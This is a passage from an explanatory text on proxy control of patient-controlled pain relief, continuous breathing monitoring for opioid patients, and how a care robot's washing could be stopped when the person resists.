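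Another person then has to hold the control. Experience with children's pain relief suggests that this proxy needs training, clear responsibility for that one patient and a good view of the patient's face. Something also has to replace the protection patients had when no dose came unless they pressed the button themselves. For opioids, Fazio and Firestone recommend continuous monitoring of oxygen or breathing. In 42% of the cases in one review of insurance claims, a nurse had checked the patient less than two hours before anyone discovered the breathing problem. Brief checks can also mislead because they wake the patient, whose breathing then improves for a while.

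No sensor measures willingness as directly as an oxygen monitor measures oxygen. A robot could slow down when the person stiffens, cries out or pulls away, and the proxy could treat any of these as a refusal even if the care plan calls for a wash. The proxy should be able to stop the robot but not override the person's resistance, just as nobody outside an X-ray cabinet can cancel the stop inside it. If the person resists every time, a human carer should take over, because a carer's hands can feel the person tense up before the person pulls away.
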